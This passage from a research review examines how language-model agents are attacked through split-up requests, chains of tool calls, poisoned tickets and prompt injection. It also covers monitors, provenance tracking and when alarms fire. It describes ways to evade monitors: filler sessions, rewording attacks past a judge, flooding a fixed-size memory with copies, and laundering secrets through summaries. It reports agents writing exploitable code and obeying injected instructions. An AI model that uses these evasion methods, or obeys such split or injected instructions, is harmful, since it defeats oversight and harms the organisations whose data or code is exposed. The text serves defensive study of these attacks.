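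No monitor could find 90% of those attackers without flagging nearly everyone. The steady precision probably reflects the proportion of attackers among the test users. Brown and colleagues conclude that filler can still cause many false alarms.

### Reading less of the log

A provider with a long-context model could have the model read everything instead of selecting fragments. Azarafrooz compared this with using a bounded set of fragments on CSTM-Bench, a test with 26 attacks, including the mosaic attack and semantic laundering, and 28 harmless cases. Half of the harmless cases are ordinary work, and half imitate the pattern of an attack, for example a long series of approvals followed by one more request.

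Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each case from three inputs: every session separately, the full log of what users wrote, or the 50 messages that a ranking program picked as most surprising. Then Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the attack sessions that had looked suspicious on their own. It had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses, and had up to six attempts to get each session past the judge.

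| What the judge read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The rewording cut the judge's recall by almost half, even when it read the full log. The longest log filled only about 15% of what the model could read, so lack of space wasn't the cause. After the rewording, 12 attacks had no session that looked suspicious on its own, and the judge caught only five of them from the full log. It also missed six attacks in the full log that it still caught when it read sessions separately. Azarafrooz's explanation is that the many sessions that looked like authorised work outweighed the few suspicious ones.

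The fragments left out much of that reassuring material. They also led to fewer false alarms.

The original attacks were too easy for a test of memory. The judge caught all 26 from single sessions, although its high rate of false alarms suggests that it was quick to flag. Even in the mosaic attack, the closest to the organisation chart, it flagged at least one session both before and after the rewording. When it read the full log instead, it missed that attack in both versions.

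With so few cases, how the three methods compare is uncertain. On the reworded attacks, using the fragments caught seven that using the full log missed, and the reverse happened once. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. All the judging and rewriting used Claude models. Opus was trying to get past the single-session judge and never saw how the program ranked messages. An attacker who knew the ranking could try to keep the important messages out of the set.

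The set of fragments also adds computation that is easy to overlook. A provider can reuse stored computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but each new message may reorder the fragments. On average, only about 44% of the list stayed in place from one check to the next, so the judge had to reprocess much of it.

An attacker can also write messages meant to mislead the monitor. Azarafrooz included cases in which the attacker uses a final session to claim that everything before it was an authorised security drill. The monitor can't verify this claim because it arrives in the same stream as everything else, so the test counts dropping the alarm as a missed attack.

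### An inventory of what the account has obtained

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records which capabilities the assistant has provided and keeps no messages. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model marks which of those the assistant provided. It reads only the assistant's output, because an attacker can easily invent an innocent reason for a request.

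Suppose the company's experts decide that an organisation chart has four parts. In one session, the user learns the names of several teams and who stands in for their managers. In the next, they ask about opening hours. In the last, they learn the team names again and who heads each team.

| | Team names | Team heads | Deputies | Reporting lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
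| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Magnet combines the sessions with a bitwise OR, which puts a 1 in each column where at least one session has a 1:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor v_3 = 1010 \lor 0000 \lor 1100 = 1110.$$

The account now has three of the four parts, so a monitor with a threshold of 75% would flag it. The question about opening hours added nothing to the inventory, and neither did learning the team names a second time. Entries never leave the inventory, so an attacker can't use filler to push them out.

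Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors that used the same list and language model. One, described earlier, judged each session alone. The other, which they call compression, kept the 20 messages that most resembled the capabilities on the list and judged them together, much like Azarafrooz's set of fragments. The counts below, and Magnet's precision, follow from the other published figures.

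| Detector | Attacks flagged, of 168 | Recall | Harmless cases flagged, of 168 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 44.6% | 3 | 96.2% |
| Compression | 121 | 72.0% | 7 | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 6 | 95.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from looking across sessions. Compression caught 46 more attacks than the single-session detector. Magnet caught only five more than compression, which is too few to show that an inventory is the better kind of memory.

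Stronger support for the inventory comes from a second test, in which Isak and Dressman copied the messages from one attack session many times. At 25 copies, recall had fallen from 59% to 43% for compression and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. Compression's recall fell between 15 copies, when it was 71%, and 20 copies, when it was 44%. This drop would be expected from a memory with 20 places, since 20 copies of one high-ranking message can fill it. Removing duplicates would stop the simplest version of this attack, but the attacker could reword each copy.

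Copies should not have affected Magnet, because it combines sessions with an OR, which ignores duplicates. But its recall varied between 62% and 73%, so the language model that fills in the inventory must have marked some sessions differently from one test to the next.

### Lists and long-lived accounts

Both attacks in the Magnet test belonged to categories already on the experts' list, so the results show how well the detectors recognise attacks that someone has anticipated. Isak and Dressman compare the list to the signatures older security software uses to recognise known threats, and they acknowledge that the list won't detect an attack with a new structure. In the example, the inventory works only because the company thought to list the parts of an organisation chart.

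An inventory that never forgets also never forgets a mistake. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of the four parts in 1% of harmless sessions, independently. After 100 sessions, the chance that a given part has a 1 is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and the chance that at least three of the four do is about 53%. More than half of the customers who had used the assistant 100 times would get a flag without learning anything sensitive.

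Correct entries could cause the same trouble. A supplier who has worked with the company for years may well have learned most of the team names, heads and deputies for legitimate reasons. The company could let entries expire after a few months, but a patient attacker could then wait that long between questions.

Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to the attacks to see whether filler hides an attacker, and all three detectors still worked fairly well. The test didn't measure how many harmless accounts would collect enough entries to be flagged over months of normal use, which a provider would also need to know.

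### Searching for related questions

A monitor can also store past questions and search them whenever a new one arrives, as Liao and colleagues' system does. Ordinary search tools look for similar wording or topics, but the pieces of one plan may have neither in common. In their example, someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets might ask about security features on tickets, printing at home and resale websites.

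They therefore trained a small search model to place questions from the same plan close together. When a new question arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours and gives the question and its neighbours to a guard model. With Qwen3 8B as the guard, recall rose from 52% with one neighbour to 66% with three and 74% with five, while precision stayed at about 92%. When Liao and colleagues instead supplied five questions they knew came from the same plan, recall was 77%, so a better search could add little with five neighbours.

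A larger guard didn't help. Qwen3 14B made fewer false accusations but flagged only 59% of the harmful cases with five neighbours.

The search becomes less reliable when other people ask about similar things. In a store of 50,000 real ChatGPT questions, the top result came from the right plan 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after Liao and colleagues added five similar questions from other plans for each search. With still more competing plans in the store, the top result was right for 51% to 62% of harmful questions, depending on the search model, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones.

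A monitor that searches only one account's history would avoid most of this confusion, but it would lose track of users who change accounts. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that searches all traffic without using accounts, and reports a recall above 76% with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. In a later study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues tested this monitor against harmless users who needed the same answers as the attackers. At the settings they had chosen in advance, the monitor stopped no attacks. Settings that spared the harmless users blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

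Searching also requires the provider to keep people's questions, some of which may be about medical or legal matters, and to decide who may read them and for how long. An inventory needs only a few bits per account. But a reviewer who learns only that an account has three of the four parts of an organisation chart can't tell a long-standing supplier from an attacker without reading at least some of the conversations.

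## Tool calls, files and code that carry harm from step to step

Much of what an agent writes is for later steps rather than for the user. It saves notes in a file, adds a row to a database or summarizes a long document. A later step, or another agent, then treats that output as ordinary input. A monitor that tracks only the assistant's messages to a user account can miss harmful content in these files, records and summaries.

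### How the origin gets lost

Azarafrooz illustrates semantic laundering with a secret that passes through three sessions. In the first, it is a configuration value whose name marks it as secret. In the second, an agent summarises the configuration for a weekly digest and puts the secret in a neutral sentence. In the third, an agent attaches the text to a status update and sends it externally.

A summary of a sensitive file keeps the content but drops the signs that it is sensitive, such as the field name and the file's access rules. A monitor can still find exact copies by searching for the original text, but it will miss a rewording. For example, if the company's personnel records state that Dana reports to Omar, a note might mention that Omar approves Dana's holidays, and the agent that later sends the note to a supplier sees only a remark about holidays.

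*Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* calls the missing record of origin a provenance gap and points out that many defences still assume a single continuous conversation that the defender can read.

### Chains of tool calls

An agent can also do harm through a series of routine-looking actions within one session. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) generated attacks as chains of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. GPT-4.1 planned each chain, ran every call in a simulated environment such as a bank or an office, and fixed the calls that failed. Another model wrote innocent-sounding requests that would lead an agent to make all the calls except the last. GPT-4.1 then had up to three turns to persuade a real agent to make the last call.

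The average attack success rate across 483 cases and eight agents was 80.0% after one turn and 91.2% after three. GPT-4.1, which also judged the results, rated fewer than 1% of the attacking prompts as harmful on their own, so a monitor that read each message separately would have had very little to flag.

However, Li and colleagues inserted an invented history of earlier requests, calls and results, so the agents had not made those calls themselves. A monitor with its own log would detect the invention.

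The history also accounts for only part of the attack's success. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single prompt with the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time. The history probably explains less than that 22-point difference, because the full attack could also try again after a refusal.

Success was much lower on real file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the rest. GPT-4.1 completed 35.5% of the attacks with a prepared chain and 12.5% without one. The comparison covered only 32 tasks, so these rates represent about 11 successes with a chain and four without.

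All five defences in the study consist of text added to the agent's instructions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1.

| Defence | After one turn | After three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 93.4 |
| Mark the user's text with a special character | 85.3 | 92.5 |
| Warn about ten common failures | 85.1 | 93.2 |
| Summarise the user's intent so far | 79.3 | 87.0 |
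| Weigh harms against benefits before each call | 58.6 | 86.7 |
| ToolShield: lessons from earlier attacks | 68.5 | 78.1 |

Weighing harms and benefits stopped the most attacks at first, but the attacker regained most of the lost success by rephrasing. ToolShield held up better against rephrasing, though it had the advantage of learning from attacks in the same environments, and more than three quarters of the attacks still got past it.

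When Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exact text of a defence, the attacker's success rate fell by 7 to 10 points. The attacker had begun to argue openly against the defence, which gave the agent something to refuse. A more sensible attacker could read the text and carry on as before, so this result doesn't show that providers can safely publish their defences.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on a benchmark of 644 cases in 28 environments, covering five kinds of long attack. One of these extends the STAC method by automatically rewriting prompts that fail. This attack succeeded 73.3% of the time against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and between 90.4% and 96.3% of the time against five other models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

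Open persuasion worked far less well on Claude, at 27.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches the model to resist persuasion but not to notice a series of innocent steps. That is plausible, but the difference in turns may also have contributed, since the persuader had only seven and the chain-builder had 20.

They tried two defences against both attacks: a safety reminder in the agent's instructions, and Llama Guard as a monitor of the prompts. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, averaged over all six models.

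| Attack | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | 56 | 24 | 53 |
| Tool chains | 91 | 72 | 54 |

Llama Guard did much better against the chains, although the prompts in them were supposed to look harmless. Perhaps the automatic rewriting made some prompts more explicit. The test counts only the attacks each defence stopped, so Llama Guard may also have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

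### Three tickets and a working exploit

Both of these benchmarks use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Code allows a stricter test, since testers can run it and try to break in. In MOSAIC-Bench, the set of three-ticket attacks on coding agents, Steinberg and Gal started each finished web application and ran a prepared exploit against it. They rechecked 100 of the reported successes by hand and confirmed all of them.

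The attacker in this test is someone who can write tickets, such as a malicious employee or an intruder with a stolen account. The agent receives one ticket per session and is never told of a harmful purpose. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate chains and kept 199. In each, the application is secure after the first two tickets and becomes exploitable with the third. The chains cover 31 classes of weakness in ten applications.

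Nine coding agents from six companies produced exploitable code in 53.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 85.9% (GPT 5.3) of the chains. The agents refused only twice in nearly 1,800 runs, both times on the same chain. These rates apply to carefully selected tickets, so they don't measure how often a company's ordinary tickets combine into a security hole.

The researchers also asked four of the agents for the whole change in a single direct request. This produced exploitable code in 0% to 20.4% of cases. The two Claude models refused 78% to 89% of the time, while the two GPT models usually complied but wrote secure code.

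It is unclear how much of this difference comes from splitting the work. An appendix describes the direct requests as ordinary engineering tickets that state the change in technical terms. But in one refusal the paper quotes, Claude objects that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability". If some requests did name the flaw, the agents were reacting partly to the stated purpose. Testing a single request that hid the purpose would separate the effect of splitting the work from the effect of hiding its purpose.

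### How much memory helps

Steinberg and Gal never define their estimate that keeping all three tickets in one session closes about half of the gap at the median, or show how they calculated it. The natural definition is

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{separate sessions} - \text{one session}}{\text{separate sessions} - \text{direct request}},$$

where each term is the percentage of exploitable results. The published numbers give the following:

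| Agent | Direct request | Separate sessions | Drop in one session | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 20.4% | 85.9% | 22.6 points | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 58.8% | 15.4 points | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 53.3% | 10.4 points | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.3% | 61.8% | 2.0 points | 4% |

The median is about 23%, and no agent reaches 50%. The paper also uses "gap" for the difference between attack success and the share of exploits that reviewers miss. When each model's attack success is compared with its own miss rate as a reviewer, this gap is 4% to 31%. The Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed when they kept their memory, but they weren't part of the direct-request test, so their shares are unknown.

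Memory therefore probably accounts for closer to a quarter of the gap than to a half. This fits the set-up, because an agent in a new session can still read the code from the earlier tickets. Keeping the conversation adds little more than the wording of those tickets and the agent's remarks about them.

### What helped the reviewers

Many teams have a second model review code before they accept it. Steinberg and Gal gave reviewers the combined changes from all three tickets, using only changes they had confirmed to be exploitable. The table gives the percentage that each reviewer approved.

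| Reviewer | Changes only | With the full repository | Changes only, told to look for exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Average of ten reviewers | 24.8 | 16.4 | Not tested on all ten |

Access to the full repository roughly halved the misses for the Claude and GPT reviewers but made almost no difference for GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, did 11 points worse with it, perhaps because the extra code distracted it from the changes.

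The instruction to look for exploits helped all five reviewers that received it, though it helped GPT 5.4 least. Under the ordinary instruction, the reviewer acts as a senior engineer who checks quality and correctness. Under the exploit instruction, it acts as an attacker, tries to construct a working exploit, and rejects the change only if it can name the type of weakness. Reviewers given the exploit instruction missed between 3.0% and 17.6% of the exploits.

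Gemma caught 88.4% of the attacks at about a tenth of a cent per review, compared with 18 to 20 cents for the larger models. It rejected 28 of 608 real changes that open-source projects had accepted in 2025, a false-positive rate of 4.6%. The rate ranged from zero in two projects to 12% in another. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the larger reviewers, so it is unclear how many false alarms come with Sonnet's 3.0%.

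Steinberg and Gal used reviewers with the ordinary instruction to help choose the chains, which probably makes the new instruction look more effective than it is. An attacker could also test tickets against an exploit-hunting reviewer before submitting them. A team that reviews each ticket separately would show its reviewer less than the combined changes.

The paper also reports that one Claude reviewer and one GPT reviewer together catch all 199 chains. But its opening example got past two Claude and two GPT reviewers, so the pair would have missed it, at least under those conditions. Using two reviewers with different weaknesses may still be a good idea, because the Claude models were better at spotting flaws in authentication and the GPT models were better at spotting data that leaks through an altered response.

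Semgrep, a conventional program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, raised a security warning on 43.7% of the chains. Any security warning counted as a detection, even if it concerned a different problem. Semgrep did best where untrusted input flows straight into a dangerous operation, and worse where the flaw is in the application's logic.

### Tracking where data came from

A defender can also record the origin of every piece of data and limit where it may go, without judging whether a step looks suspicious. This is called information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, traces the idea back to work by Denning in 1976. Each item carries a label, and anything made from several items inherits the restrictions on all of them. If $A(r)$ is the set of people who may receive record $r$, then

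$$A(\text{summary of } r_1 \text{ and } r_2) = A(r_1) \cap A(r_2).$$

A summary of two records may go only to someone with permission to see both. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies this rule in a system called FLOWSEAL. For each sensitive record, the operator registers the owner and the people who may see it. Ordinary code outside the model then checks every release, even if a user has persuaded the model to send the record. The note about Dana's holidays would keep the label of the personnel record it came from, however the agent worded the note.

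Labels can also mark data as untrusted. This helps against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. CaMeL, a design from 2025, splits the agent into two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the steps. The other processes the untrusted text but has no access to tools. The program can pass that text around, and the system tracks its origin, but the first model never reads it.

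CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection can fail between agents. A lead agent may paste untrusted text into its instructions to another agent, which then treats the whole message as a trusted request. They call this boundary laundering, and something similar happens to the secret in the weekly digest. They propose sending instructions and data through separate channels and refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

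The test ran 949 attacks against each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for nearly all the successes. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defense, so the test can't show any benefit for that model. Attacks that adapt to the target might succeed more often.

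Tracking can also fail when data affects a result indirectly. Suppose a program starts with the word "tulips" and changes it to "roses" only if the personnel record shows that Dana reports to Omar. If she doesn't, the word stays "tulips", and a simple tracker finds no connection between it and the record. But anyone who knows the program can infer from "tulips" that Dana doesn't report to Omar. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's tracker, which they build on, can miss dependencies of this kind.

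### What tracking costs

CaMeL's first model has to write its plan before any data arrives. If a document later shows that the task needs a step that isn't in the plan, the agent can't add it. The agent may also carry on with the wrong data, for example when another agent returns figures for a period it didn't request.

CaMeL reduced agents' completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction was 13.4 points. The separate channels reduced the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for the strongest two. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without rules about where data may go, so any reduction from such rules would add to these losses.

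Rules about data become burdensome because labels spread. If the assistant reads the reporting lines to route a complaint, its context contains protected data from then on. A strict system then has to assume that everything the assistant writes may draw on that data, even an answer about opening hours. Researchers call this label creep. Over a long run, nearly everything can end up labeled, so the labels no longer distinguish sensitive data from the rest.

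*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) simulated this for teams of agents. It counted the tool calls that bring in sensitive data or take place after an agent has been exposed to it, since a strict system might block any of these. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing all communication through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections.

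Labels spread less when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, and when the work was divided among more agents. But when every agent can talk to every other, $n$ agents have $n(n-1)/2$ connections to watch, so going from five agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system must sometimes lift labels. Their simulation measured how far labels spread, but it contained no language models, so it can't show how many real tasks would fail.

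Someone then has to decide when lifting a label is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses human approval and signed evidence of origin, which might justify looser rules for code from a known maintainer. Approval takes time, and the approver faces the same difficulty as the agent, because a remark about who approves Dana's holidays looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know why the label is there.

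*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that audits an agent's run after it ends. It traces which sources influenced which actions, including through the agent's own decisions, and a person can then check whether each flow was harmful. It blocks nothing during the run, so a harmful email, for example, would already have been sent. On 400 test scenarios, it detected these influences with 92.1% precision and 93.5% recall. It did far better than FIDES, an earlier label-based system, but NeuroTaint's developers built the test around the kinds of influence it is designed to detect.

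### When the user is the attacker

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it doesn't address their attacks, in which the user misleads the agent. The three-ticket attacks pose the same difficulty, since the tickets are the agent's legitimate instructions. Signed evidence of origin could even help this attacker, because the tickets do come from an authorised colleague's account.

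Labels on private data work better here, because they limit what users receive no matter how they ask for it. But the labels only combine restrictions that already exist. The assistant may tell customers who looks after invoices and who covers for a manager on leave. If a customer $u$ may receive each of these facts, then

$$u \in A(r_1), \dots, u \in A(r_n) \;\Rightarrow\; u \in A(r_1) \cap \dots \cap A(r_n).$$

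So the customer may also receive everything the facts reveal together, including the organisation chart. To prevent this, the company would need a separate rule about combinations, and someone would have to list the parts of a chart in advance. An inventory of what an account has obtained requires the same kind of list. Data labels don't help against a security hole built from three ordinary code changes, because none of the changes contains anything private.

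Li and colleagues recommend checks on the agent's actions, such as asking for confirmation before it deletes something or comparing the state of the system before and after. Comparing states can reveal damage no matter who gave the orders. A confirmation request protects the account's owner only if it reaches them, because an attacker who controls the conversation will approve the action.

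## Watching an agent's whole run and flagging harm in time

A check on an agent's actions prevents damage only if it comes before the damaging action. If a monitor flags a stolen file after the agent has emailed it, the operator can investigate but can't get the file back. Most tests give a monitor full credit for flagging a harmful run at any point, even at the last message. The benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 also measures when the monitor raises the flag.

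### The harm window

Each monitor in this benchmark gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10 to every message it judges. Let $\sigma_t$ be the score at message $t$, $C$ the set of messages the monitor scores, and $\theta$ the operator's threshold. The first flag comes at

$$t^* = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}.$$

Only the first flag counts, because in real use it would end the run.

The harm window opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful. It closes at $X$, the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. The interval metric is the share of harmful runs whose first flag lands in the window:

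$$P(E \le t^* \le X \mid \text{harmful run}).$$

The operator wants to maximize this share while flagging no more than 10% of harmless runs. A flag on $X$ is still in time, because the monitor checks the call before the program carries it out.

The window starts only once the agent acts on a harmful request, because the request alone hurts nobody. The same measure therefore works for split tasks, where the user is the attacker, and for prompt injections, where the harmful instruction arrives in a tool result.

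One test run has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. The user wants a company's financial data and has the agent get it using employees' passwords, one request at a time, with unrelated requests in between. The window runs from message 25 to message 68.

| First flag at message | What the agent is doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning a search of public web pages | Early |
| 14 | Drafting a deceptive email | Early |
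| 25 | Announcing that it will send the email | In time |
| 67 | Announcing that it will send the data to the attacker | In time |
| 71 | Reporting that it has finished | Late |

Flags at messages 25 and 67 earn the same credit, although by message 67 the agent has already collected passwords and logged in to the company's systems. The metric measures only whether a flag came early enough to prevent the final goal, not the damage done along the way. Most windows for a timely flag are shorter than this one, with a median of 10 messages for split tasks and two for injections, where the agent decides to obey and then makes the tool call.

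### The runs and their labels

The benchmark contains 6,219 runs:

| Kind of run | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | 582 | 583 |
| Split tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | 0 |
| Split tasks that the agent refuses partway | 0 | 1,644 |
| Prompt injections | 1,881 | 947 |

The tasks come from two older test sets. For the split tasks, Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, wrote all the agent's messages and made up the tool results. For the injections, Gemma continued recorded runs from about the point where the injected instruction appears. In the harmless injection runs, the agent reads the instruction and ignores it.

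Pramod and colleagues gave Gemma the attacker's goal to show it what each piece was for, which could have left clues that a real run wouldn't contain. To check, they regenerated 50 harmful runs without giving Gemma the goal. After eight messages, a monitor could tell these from harmless runs about as well as before (an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.885). Giving Gemma the goal therefore probably left few clues, but other patterns in its output might still help a monitor.

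Claude Opus 5 marked where each window opens in the split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the same runs and chose the same message in 27 (67.5%). An earlier round of labelling placed the opening at a different message in 294 of 548 runs, typically about three messages sooner. In a window of 10 messages, moving the opening by three can change whether a flag counts as early or timely.

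In 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task runs, Opus found no action that was harmful in itself, so the timing results exclude them. But these runs are the closest to a pure decomposition attack. If someone got the organisation chart through questions that the assistant is allowed to answer, the run would probably have no harm window.

### Detecting harm and detecting it in time

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen use a general language model with a written prompt, and three use guard models. Four of the prompted monitors show the main differences:

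- Current action: reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it.
- Overall intent: reads everything so far, scores every message, and rates the intent behind all the tasks together.
- Action in context: reads everything so far but rates only the agent's current action.
- Extracted evidence: picks out at least five revealing quotations from the run, then rates the agent from those quotations and the user's first message.

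The table shows their results on split tasks, with Gemma as the monitor. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful runs flagged in time, first with the best threshold for timing and then with a threshold set in advance.

| Monitor | AUC | Recall (%) | In time, best threshold | In time, threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | 0.904 | 78.4 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6 | 16.6 | 3.8 |
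| Action in context | 0.952 | 94.3 | 43.3 | 21.4 |
| Extracted evidence | 0.953 | 93.2 | 49.5 | 37.8 |

The overall-intent monitor distinguishes harmful runs from harmless ones most accurately, but its timing is the worst. Even the extracted-evidence monitor flags fewer than half of the harmful runs in time. Nearly all the badly timed flags are too early, and no monitor flags more than 3% of harmful runs late.

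Much of the difference comes from which messages each monitor can flag. The overall-intent monitor also scores the user's messages, and it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful message. The metric counts this flag as early, although stopping there would prevent the same harm. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the overall-intent monitor's share of timely flags rose from 16.6% to 41.0%, close to the 43.3% for action in context.

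The team used the test runs themselves to choose the best threshold for each figure in the recall column and the first timing column, so a monitor may not achieve both figures at the same threshold. They set a single threshold for the last column using 58 separate harmless runs.

A lower threshold also moves the first flag earlier. Suppose a monitor scores the draft email in the example at 6 and the decision to send it at 9. With a threshold of 8, the monitor first flags the decision to send, which is in time, but lowering the threshold to 5 makes it flag the draft, which is early. An operator who tunes a monitor only for recall and false alarms may therefore get many early flags without noticing.

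With thresholds set in advance, the current-action monitor had better timing than the action-in-context monitor, partly because the latter's threshold turned out too low and flagged 13% of harmless runs instead of 10%. But the order stayed the same when the team averaged over 500 random choices of harmless runs, with extracted evidence still first at 35.9%, followed by current action at 32.7% and action in context at 26.0%. The current-action monitor did, however, miss 21.6% of harmful runs entirely, compared with 4.0% for the action-in-context monitor.

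The results varied with the model used as the monitor, but judging actions in context still gave better timing than judging overall intent on all ten models, with the best threshold for each. Long reasoning wasn't worth the extra output. With Qwen3.6 27B, it multiplied the monitor's output by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the AUC for all four prompts tested. With Gemma, it raised the AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 but multiplied the output by at least 49.

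### Judging content and judging actions

On prompt injections, what the monitor judges matters much more:

| Monitor | AUC | Recall (%) | In time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | 0.921 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| Overall intent | 0.521 | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Action in context | 0.985 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Extracted evidence | 0.990 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

Every injection run contains a malicious instruction, and harmful and harmless runs differ only in whether the agent obeys it. The overall-intent monitor reacts to the instruction itself. It gave 63% of the harmless runs the maximum score, so it would flag them even at the highest possible threshold.

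The action-in-context monitor reads the same conversation, but its prompt asks about the agent's current action. If the agent ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task, there is nothing to flag. A similar change to a prompt from earlier research raised the AUC from 0.511 to 0.852 with Gemma, and from 0.617 to 0.987 with Qwen3.6 27B. That prompt originally covered only user messages and tool results, so part of the gain may come from the monitor seeing the agent's messages at all.

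Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 on split tasks but only 0.803 on injections. It classifies text using a list of harm categories, none of which covers an agent that follows injected instructions. Replacing the list with the benchmark's own policy made no difference on injections.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* also gives reason to doubt content checks, arguing that recognising a well-developed injection is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. But an operator may still want to know about an injection that the agent ignored, because it is a real attack. Checking content can therefore be worthwhile if a flag triggers a milder response than stopping the agent.

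None of these monitors was tested against an attacker who could change the plan. In a small test, Pramod and colleagues had Gemma reword recorded runs to get past a monitor. Gemma had up to five attempts per run, with the monitor's reasons as feedback. It got past the overall-intent monitor on five of 40 injections and two of 40 split tasks. Against the action-in-context monitor, at the thresholds for 10% false alarms, it succeeded on none of the injections and one split task. A real attacker could ask for different actions, but in the split tasks Gemma couldn't change the agent's tool calls, which are much of what an action monitor judges.

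### When the agent refuses

To create the refusal runs, the team copied 548 harmful runs up to a chosen point and had Gemma write a refusal there. Each run has three versions. In the strictest version, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful, so a monitor that judges actions should find nothing to flag.

At thresholds that flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs, the current-action monitor flagged 28% of these refusal runs, the extracted-evidence monitor 38%, the action-in-context monitor 47% and the overall-intent monitor 95%. The overall-intent monitor gave the refusal message itself an average score of 9.3 out of 10. When an agent declines because the requests look like fraud, its explanation is evidence about the user's intent, which this monitor is prompted to assess.

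The current-action and action-in-context monitors gave the refusals the lowest possible score. All their false alarms came from earlier messages copied from the harmful runs. These are largely the same early flags as before, so the refusal test is not independent evidence of a second weakness.

Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on how the operator uses it. Blocking the run prevents no harm, because the agent was about to refuse, and a reviewer may waste time on the flag. But the user was attempting an attack and may try again in a new session, so the flag could be useful to a stateful monitor that tracks the account.

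### Are early flags errors or warnings?

Pramod and colleagues used a language model to help examine 21 early flags. Eighteen marked preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message. Two marked steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. The remaining flag had no harmful content before it.

Comparing harmful and harmless runs also suggests that early flags are informative. With thresholds set in advance, the action-in-context monitor flagged 74% of harmful runs before the window, but only 13% of harmless runs at any point. For extracted evidence, the figures were 52% and 8%. In both cases, the rate was about six times as high for harmful runs. However, the harmless runs were ordinary tasks, and a security team drafting a deceptive email to train its colleagues would probably set off many more alarms.

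Some early flags are of little use. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 216 runs of coding agents. In half the runs, the agent goes wrong at a known step, and in the other half it completes the same task properly. A flag counts as timely only if it comes at that step or in the next three.

| Monitor | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Timely, of detected runs (%) |
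|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1 | 77.8 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 95.4 | 5.6 | 89 |
| Flags at random steps | Not applicable | Not applicable | 24 |

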